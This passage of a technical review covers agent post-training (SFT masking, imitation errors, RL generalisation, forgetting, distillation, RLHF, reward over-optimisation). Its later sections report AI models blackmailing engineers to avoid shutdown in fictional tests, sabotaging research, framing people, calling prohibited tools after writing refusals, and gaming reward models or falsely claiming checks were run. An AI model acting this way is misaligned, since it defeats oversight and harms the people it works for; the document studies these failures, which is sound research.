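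Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions that the agent wrote, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set that came from the environment. Standard SFT sets $\lambda = 0$. The loss never includes tokens from the task prompt.

In the pharyngitis attempt, $\mathcal{A}$ covers the two programs, and $\mathcal{O}$ covers the error message and the returned score. If the model gives the comma before `probability=True` a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9, it adds 0.11. Because $\mathcal{A}$ includes the failed first program, SFT on this trajectory makes both the bug and the repair more likely. A trainer can also mask the first program but leave it in the context, so the model learns only what to do after such an error.

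The usual reason for masking the environment's text is that the agent never has to write it. This text made up about 45% of the tokens in the 50,000 command-line terminal trajectories that Zhang and colleagues used. A model that learned to produce this text might also keep writing after its own command and invent the result.

Masking may make later RL less effective, however. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with the mask ($\lambda = 0$) and without it ($\lambda = 1$), then gave each version the same GRPO training. After SFT, the smaller model solved 4.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the mask and 4.4% without. After GRPO, the unmasked version solved 7.2% and the masked version 5.6%. The larger unmasked model did worse than the masked one on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with 16 attempts per task (27.0% against 23.6%). Masked SFT had left the models worse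 at predicting terminal output than they were before training, which may have made it harder for RL to find useful alternatives. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the largest of these gaps is about three tasks.

### How errors grow over a long task

Suppose an agent chooses an acceptable action 95% of the time, and one bad action ruins the task. Over 30 turns, it succeeds with probability $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$. If it chose acceptably 99% of the time, that probability would rise to about 0.74. This calculation applies however the agent learned, but it underestimates success for agents that can repair their mistakes.

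Imitation also doesn't teach an agent to recover from mistakes that the demonstrator never makes. If the demonstrator always sets `probability=True`, the demonstrations contain no example of the `predict_proba` error or how to respond to it. An agent trained on them will sometimes omit the option and get the error. Because the error is unfamiliar, the agent's next action is more likely to be wrong, which can lead to a still less familiar state.

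Ross and Bagnell stated the classical result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Over $T$ steps, the learner's expected total cost satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert. The square comes from the time left after the first mistake. The chance that this mistake happens at a given step is at most $\epsilon$, and in the worst case every remaining step then goes wrong too. Adding up the losses gives at most $\epsilon(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$, which is about $\epsilon T^2/2$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 30 steps, the agent makes 0.3 mistakes on average if they do not spread, and up to 4.65 if each first mistake ruins the rest.

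A pretrained model has read many error messages, so the worst case is unlikely for a language-model agent. Demonstrations that include mistakes and repairs also help. A more direct remedy, according to the theory, is to let the learner act and train it in the states it reaches. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that such on-policy learning can do better even when the same expert provides the supervision. Environment RL also trains on the learner's own states, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that it mainly helps agents recover from errors.

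### Generalising to new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) is the best-known comparison of SFT and RL. It used a card game, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and a navigation task with street scenes. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions during training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

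All runs started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after some initial SFT. One branch then continued with SFT and the other with PPO, using equal compute. The table gives success rates in the card game and per-step accuracy in navigation (%), both under the unseen rule.

| Task | Shared start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
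| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the model worse under the new rule in every case. RL improved it each time, though by only 3 to 3.5 points in the card game. RL helped far more when the rule stayed the same and the scenery changed. Training on New York routes with RL raised success on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

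Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the demonstrations caused much of this failure. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can get every training example right without using it. They tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", the model scored zero when the prompt renamed the commands. They then tested a version in which the prompt gave new names but the game accepted only the old ones. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new names.

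The cure was to give the commands random names in each training example. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder puzzles. These are the success rates (%) for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed commands (mean of three versions) | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on actions only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT with varied command names | 91 | 88 | 9 |
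| SFT with reasoning | 100 | 58 | 28 |
| SFT with both | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 67 | 10 |

This is good evidence that SFT can generalise to new instructions, but weaker evidence that it matches RL. The reasoning in the demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same task, so the best SFT model was partly copying the results of RL. In Sokoban, the RL baseline was also rewarded for matching an expert's next action, which is closer to imitation than to learning from whether the puzzle was solved. With Llama-3.1-8B, that baseline solved only 43% of the original puzzles.

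*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also objects that the studies behind the common view were run under different conditions. For example, Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and another study used only brief training.

Studies of interactive agents mostly suggest that skills learned through RL transfer to new tasks. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained on some tasks in an environment improved substantially on others in the same environment. Zhang and colleagues tested their terminal agents on code-editing tasks that appeared in neither stage of training. Standard SFT lowered the smaller model's score from 3.0% to 1.4%, and GRPO then raised it to 9.7%. The larger model scored 2.4% before SFT, 3.9% after it and 12.7% after GRPO.

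But SFT with good data can match RL on the target benchmark. *SETA* (2026) lists results for eight-billion-parameter agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, trained with SFT alone, scored 13.0%, *SETA*'s own RL agent scored 12%, and another agent, trained with SFT and then RL, scored 6.7%. The projects used different data and harnesses, so the scores cannot be used to rank the methods, but they show that adding RL does not guarantee a better agent.

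### Forgetting

Training on a new task can also damage abilities the model already had. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Because a low learning rate reduces forgetting with any method, they ran SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. As performance on the new task rose, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

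The models trained with GRPO stayed closer to the base model than those trained with SFT, even though the GRPO runs had no KL penalty. RL raises the probability of good answers that the model already sometimes gives, whereas SFT trains it to imitate someone else's answers, which may be very different from its own. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting under both methods. A fitted curve explained 71% of the variation in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image experiment.

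The image experiment shows that SFT can also limit forgetting. A small network saw a digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so several answers were correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depends more on how far the examples are from the model's own behaviour than on the algorithm. This favours rejection sampling over a teacher's demonstrations when both are available.

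### Why SFT usually comes first

RL can only reinforce what the agent sometimes does. Suppose GRPO samples 16 attempts at a task. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, only 1.6% of groups contain a success, and the rest provide no training signal under a pass-or-fail reward. At a 5% chance, 56% of groups contain one. A short period of SFT can raise the success rate this much, partly by teaching the agent to write commands that the harness can read.

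Chu and colleagues tried RL on their base model without SFT, and every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract a solution. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained an agent to write tests for software bugs. A test counted as a success if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one. Adding demonstrations brought diminishing gains, and SFT on 5,000 trajectories reached a success rate of 39.6%. RL starting from the fine-tuned model raised it to 62.2%.

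Some newer models can skip this stage. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on existing demonstrations lowered the scores of Qwen 3.5 models on terminal tasks by up to 10 points, probably because the models were already strong. The same data raised the older Qwen 3 8B's scores by up to 9 points. They therefore ran RL directly on Qwen 3.5 9B, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%.

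### When SFT goes too far

SFT keeps pushing the probability of each demonstrated token towards 1, even after the model has learned the task. For example, if nearly all the demonstrations close the bracket after `kernel='rbf'`, SFT might leave a probability of only 0.001 for a comma, which the model would need to add another argument. The chance that at least one of 64 RL attempts includes that comma is then about 6%.

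The checkpoint with the best score after SFT can therefore be a poor place to start RL. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a three-billion-parameter coding model was trained for between 1 and 5.8 passes over its SFT data before GRPO. In every repetition, the checkpoint that scored highest before RL had the worst result afterwards. After one pass of SFT, the model's pass@1 stayed between 0.28 and 0.34 during RL. After 5.8 passes, it fell to 0.02 by step 200 of RL. Higher entropy before RL correlated with better results. In the study's second experiment, the checkpoints ranked the same before and after RL, so the reversal is not universal.

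Studies of agents have found similar results. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate the screens of an app, starting RL after one to five passes of SFT. The agent given one pass started RL with the lowest rewards but finished with the highest. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) studied data-analysis agents like the one in the pharyngitis example and found that RL added less after longer SFT. Part of the reason for the smaller gain may be that these agents started RL with higher scores.

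Too little SFT is also a risk. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL from models trained with 1, 8 and 16 passes of SFT, and training collapsed for the 1-pass and 16-pass models. Before RL, the 16-pass model had a better pass@1 than the 8-pass model, so choosing by pass@1 alone would have picked the wrong one. The paper recommends also tracking pass@k and the length of the attempts.

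*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) contradicts the claim that long SFT harms later RL. Its model nearly memorised the training data, with a loss of about 0.0004, and RL still worked as well as it did from an earlier checkpoint. The effect of long SFT probably depends on how varied the demonstrations are and how much the RL tasks differ from them. A short RL run from each of several checkpoints is a safer way to choose between them than any score taken before RL.

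### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines the learner's own attempts with a teacher's advice. The student model acts in the environment, and the teacher, without acting, computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of the student's attempt. Training then moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<i}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

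where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy of the student that made the attempt. As *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) sets it out, the attempts stay fixed during each update.

Suppose that after `kernel='rbf'` the student gives the bracket a probability of 0.9 and the comma 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the student writes the bracket, the log-ratio of teacher to student probability is $\log(0.2/0.9) = -1.50$, and training makes the bracket less likely. If it writes the comma, the log-ratio is $+2.08$, and training makes the comma more likely. The student gets this signal at that token, before any code has run, whereas GRPO would have to estimate it from the rewards of whole attempts.

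This makes on-policy distillation fast. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) cites the Qwen team's report that the method reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation of RL. However, it needs a teacher model that is better than the student and whose token probabilities are available, which rules out many commercial models. *ATOD* (2026) adds that the student can level off near the teacher's performance, because close imitation discourages departures that would earn more reward.

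Long tasks bring back a form of the compounding problem. The student's early mistakes can lead to situations the teacher would never have reached, where its guidance is less reliable. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the student's text became steadily less probable under the teacher model over the trajectory, and that longer training did not remove this trend. Its remedy is to have the teacher take some of the turns early in training, then phase these out. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) instead applies the teacher's guidance selectively. It points out that a teacher can also penalise a valid action merely for being phrased differently from its own.

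### Separating the two gains

Two technical reports from 2026 give scores after each stage of training. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on their filtered demonstrations, then trained it further on similar bugs with a variant of GRPO. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a much newer model, to work in a terminal. They used a form of rejection sampling for SFT, and for RL they used PPO with a reward based on the number of tests passed. The table also includes results for Qwen 3 8B from Ivison and colleagues. All figures are percentages of tasks solved, except on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which gives partial credit.

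| Agent | Benchmark | Start | After SFT | After RL | SFT gain | RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Master, 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 51.6 | 3.6 |
| T1, 122B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| T1, 122B | Terminal-Bench Hard | 20.0 | 28.3 | 38.0 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| T1, 122B | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Terminal-Bench Lite | 5.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
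| Qwen 3 8B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

SFT accounts for about 93% of the improvement in SWE-Master. The exact share is uncertain because the starting score of 6.2% comes from a different harness, but the older model could barely work as an agent before training on demonstrations. RL added 3.6 points, or 18 more solved problems. In a four-billion-parameter version, RL added 5.8 points, raising the score from 27.6% to 33.4%.

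On Terminal-Bench 2.1, T1 shows the opposite pattern, with 72% of the gain coming from RL. That share is probably too high, because Yang and colleagues tested a checkpoint every ten steps on this same benchmark and reported the best one. The score was 56.2% after ten steps, stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from step 20 to step 60, and peaked at 64.0% at step 110. On the other two benchmarks, SFT and RL contributed about equally.

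Yang and colleagues also trained a model with RL but no SFT, and it scored only 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below the SFT model. However, that run used different tasks, a pass-or-fail reward and a critic with no prior training, so the missing SFT may not be the main reason for the lower score. The full pipeline improved performance, but the final agent took more turns, averaging 94 per task in one evaluation, compared with 32 after SFT.

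## RLHF and how it differs from training on task outcomes

SFT needs examples from someone who can already do the task. People often find it easier to pick the clearer of two explanations, or the more tactful of two refusals, than to write a good one. RLHF trains a model on such choices.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes the standard RLHF method. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, then asked people to compare the models' answers. RL samples too many answers for people to rate each one, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict people's preferences and used its scores as the reward.

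Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer $y$, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Training minimises

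$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the reply that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one that the annotator rejected. If the model scores the chosen reply 0.4 and the rejected one 1.2, the loss is 1.17. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to 0.37.

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, so the scores can show that one reply is better than another but not that either is good. The differences between scores also add up. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

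### Optimising reward minus a KL penalty

The language model then trains on the objective

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ controls the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose a reply scores 1.8, the policy is about 400 times as likely as the reference model to produce it, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The log-ratio is 6, so the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 1.5.

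In the usual version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the policy samples replies, the reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the penalty, and PPO makes the update. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the closed-form optimum of the objective above to train the policy on the comparisons directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

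### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model is only accurate on replies like those it was trained on, and optimisation moves the policy towards other replies. A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this. A model can give three replies, and the reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that only reply C has. The last two columns give the probability of each reply after full optimisation with a strong and a weak KL penalty.

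| Reply | True quality | Score | Before training | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Average quality | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly replaces B with A. Strong optimisation finds the rare reply that the reward model overrates.

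Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Because human labels are expensive, a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the human judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised a policy against the small models and tracked its score under the large one. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before RL, the true gain from RL followed

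$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain reaches 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20, falls to 0.79 at 100 and disappears at 148. Meanwhile the small model's score keeps rising, so the trainer sees only progress.

Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the peak true score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy's divergence smaller but did not improve the true score at any given divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings.

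How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data there is. In a simplified model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the true gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $s$ is the standard deviation of true reward among replies, and $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise this limit. Because of the logarithm, adding data also raises the limit slowly. Doubling the limit requires raising $pM$ to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand relevant comparisons to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the judge, a curve of this shape explained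 97% to 99% of the variation.

DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton also fits methods that, like DPO, have no separate reward model. Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before. A decline is not inevitable, however, because a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every reply correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

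### Three differences between RLHF and environment RL

Ordinary RLHF and environment RL usually differ in who or what judges the output, how many turns the task has, and how finely the method assigns credit. They can use the same optimiser. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that PPO and GRPO are also the common choices for agents in multi-turn environments. A comparison that changes several of these factors at once cannot show which one mattered, but some experiments have come close to changing one at a time.

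*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared training on a task outcome with training on preferences. The agent played a car dealer trying to get a high price from a simulated customer. Standard RL on the sale price reached an average of 58.4, while a method that learned only from which of two conversations was preferable reached 57.1. The preferences were derived from the sale prices, so the test leaves out human error, but it shows that comparisons can be nearly as useful for training as the prices themselves.

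Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, tested two ways of rewarding each message an agent sent. Their agents negotiated with another language model, and the reward depended on the final deal. The basic version ran GRPO on each message separately and counted only the reward that the message earned immediately. In the other version, a model learned to predict the eventual reward after each message, and GRPO used that prediction as its reward.

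The prediction estimates $Q^\pi(s, a)$, the average return after sending message $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor is 0.9, so a message at turn 2 of a negotiation that earns 0.8 at turn 5 gets a target of $0.9^3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.58$. In the basic version, the same message gets a target of 0. The table gives the average discounted return on new negotiations.

| Negotiation | Start | GRPO, immediate reward | GRPO, predicted final reward | PPO on whole conversations |
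|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Project with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Looking ahead helped most when the parties had several issues to trade against each other, and it hardly helped in a simple sale. Training on whole conversations does not always work. As the PPO column shows, PPO barely improved on the starting model with only 400 conversations in each of four rounds.

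Researchers can also change only how a method divides credit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, kept the same final reward for a conversation but divided it among the turns. This improved training with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, a method that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group.

### Why good replies can add up to a bad conversation

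Suppose a user asks the data-science agent for a classifier but does not mention that missing a sick patient is much worse than a false alarm. The agent could reply with a complete, well-commented program, or it could ask which errors matter most. An annotator who sees only these two replies may well prefer the program. If the program leads to a useful classifier 40% of the time and the question 70% of the time, the annotator has labeled the worse reply as the better one.

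A reward model for single replies learns $r(x, y)$, while success over many turns depends on $Q^\pi(s, y)$. Two replies can have the same $r$ but very different values of $Q^\pi$. $Q^\pi$ also depends on what the agent does next, since asking a question is useless if the agent ignores the answer. Even perfect labels for single replies therefore do not fully determine how the agent should behave over many turns. Shani and colleagues give the example of a seller who asks for a very high price, a move that looks like a mistake in isolation but may be part of a good strategy.

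Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that rewarding single replies makes many chat models passive, so they tend to answer an unclear request directly instead of asking what the user wants.

A second problem arises when trainers apply single-reply methods to conversations. They often take a conversation from a dataset, treat everything before the last turn as the prompt, and train only the last reply. The model then learns to continue conversations that another model began, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. Imitation learners have a similar problem when they reach states their demonstrator never visited.

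RLHF can use human preferences between sequences of actions as well as between single replies. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method, people compared segments of behaviour, each a series of observations and actions. The restriction to one reply became common when RLHF moved to language models.

### Preferences over whole conversations

Shani and colleagues collected preferences between complete conversations. Their method, MTPO, also drops the Bradley–Terry score and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

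$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

During training, the model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model compares them after both end. A critic then estimates how each turn affected its conversation's chance of being preferred.

In the main test, one model taught a topic to another model that played a student. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the experiment measured agreement with Gemini rather than with people. With three-billion-parameter models, RLHF on whole conversations won 82% of comparisons against RLHF on single turns, and a variant of MTPO won 86% against RLHF on whole conversations. With 770-million-parameter models, the figures were 55% and 71%.

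The researchers told the judge in the single-turn version to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, but this did not solve the problem. In another version, they continued the conversation to its end from each of the two replies before comparing them. That version still lost to whole-conversation RLHF, 41% to 59%, with a smaller judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels from these comparisons become outdated as the policy changes.

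REFUEL, by Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, deals with changing policies by generating new conversations in each round. It stops a conversation at a random turn, has the current model $\pi_t$ write two replies $y$ and $y'$, and continues both versions to the end with a simulated user. A reward model scores the complete conversations as $R$ and $R'$. Training then adjusts the new policy $\pi$ until

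$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right) \approx R - R'$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. If $\eta = 1$ and the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the odds of $y$ against $y'$ should rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. No critic is necessary because both versions share the same history, so whatever that history contributed cancels out.

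The experiments separately vary where the history comes from and which turns are trained on. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over five turns. All four versions use the same kind of regression.

| Earlier turns come from | Training on the last turn only | Training on any turn |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| The model being trained | 54.2 | 56.6 |

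Each change adds about two and a half points. REFUEL's advantage appears later in the conversation. Its score rose from 55.2% at the first turn to 58.6% at the fifth, while the version in the top left corner fell from 60.0% to 48.4%. At turns four and five, the eight-billion-parameter REFUEL model scored three to four points above a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained for this task. With 500 test conversations, some of that gap could be due to chance.

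DPO extends to trajectories by comparing two complete attempts at a task instead of two replies. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several such methods, including DMPO for agent tasks. These methods need no reward model or critic, but *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that the supervision is coarse. If the preferred attempt contains a useless search, the loss makes that search more likely along with the rest of the attempt.

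To train their model, Wu and colleagues had a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each reply. The reward combined success at the task, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. On a set of hard maths problems, the trained model's accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the same base model when prompted to ask clarifying questions. In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

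### What each kind of reward costs and misses

Preference labels can cover goals that no program can check, such as tact or clarity, but they take more time to collect as tasks get longer. If a person needed five minutes to judge an attempt, rating the 24,000 rollouts of the GRPO runs that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA would take 2,000 hours. Many agent trajectories would take longer than five minutes to read. A reward model removes most of this work but brings back the risk of over-optimisation. Raters can also judge only what they see, so they may miss a command that failed twenty turns before a confident final message.

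For the pharyngitis task, a program computes the ROC AUC in moments and gives the same code the same score every time. But the reward would be just as high if the agent had deleted an unrelated file, or had told the user that it ran checks it never ran. An outcome reward covers manner, honesty and side effects only if someone writes a test for them. (An agent may also exploit errors in the scoring program, a problem that belongs to the design of environments.)

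### Does alignment training in chat carry over to agents?

Developers use RLHF partly to make models honest and harmless, and most of the data for this has come from chat. But an agent can do harm through its actions even when its text is acceptable. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found cases in which a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway.

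*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account from a developer. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests where the model worked as an agent and faced shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat RLHF without tool use, which had been enough for chat.

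They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning spelled out | about 30 million | 3% |
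| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats contained no tools, and the dilemma was always the user's, so chat training can carry over to agentic work. In this case it took only a small fraction of the data. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, and misbehaviour was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on scenarios close to the tests.

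Kutasov and colleagues found that selecting the agent scenarios with the preference model they used for RLHF worked worse than selecting them with a prompted language model. They think the preference model was poor at identifying proper behaviour in such situations.

Most of these experiments used SFT, so they show that training on chat data can carry over to agent tasks, but they don't show that preference training does. There is some evidence from RL. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to harmlessness training in chat made scores on the agent tests improve faster, even though the tools were never useful. Gains from training on documents about Claude's values also lasted through later RL, but that RL targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

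What carries over also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models generalised towards different values. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which the effects of safety training persisted in agents through later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed from the one in chat.

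### Combining preference and outcome rewards

Developers can combine the two by training on a mixture of tasks, each with its own reward. Kutasov and colleagues describe such a pipeline for Claude, which starts with training on documents about its values, followed by SFT and then RL in many environments, some of which target harmlessness. They warn that laboratories are rapidly adding outcome-based environments, so developers can no longer assume that their usual chat data will keep their models well behaved.

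The other way is to score each attempt on several criteria at once, as Wu and colleagues do. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes similar methods for agents that use tools. One of them, RUBAS, scores a trajectory on tool choice, tool arguments, and the safety and helpfulness of the response. Another trains agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user before taking sensitive actions.

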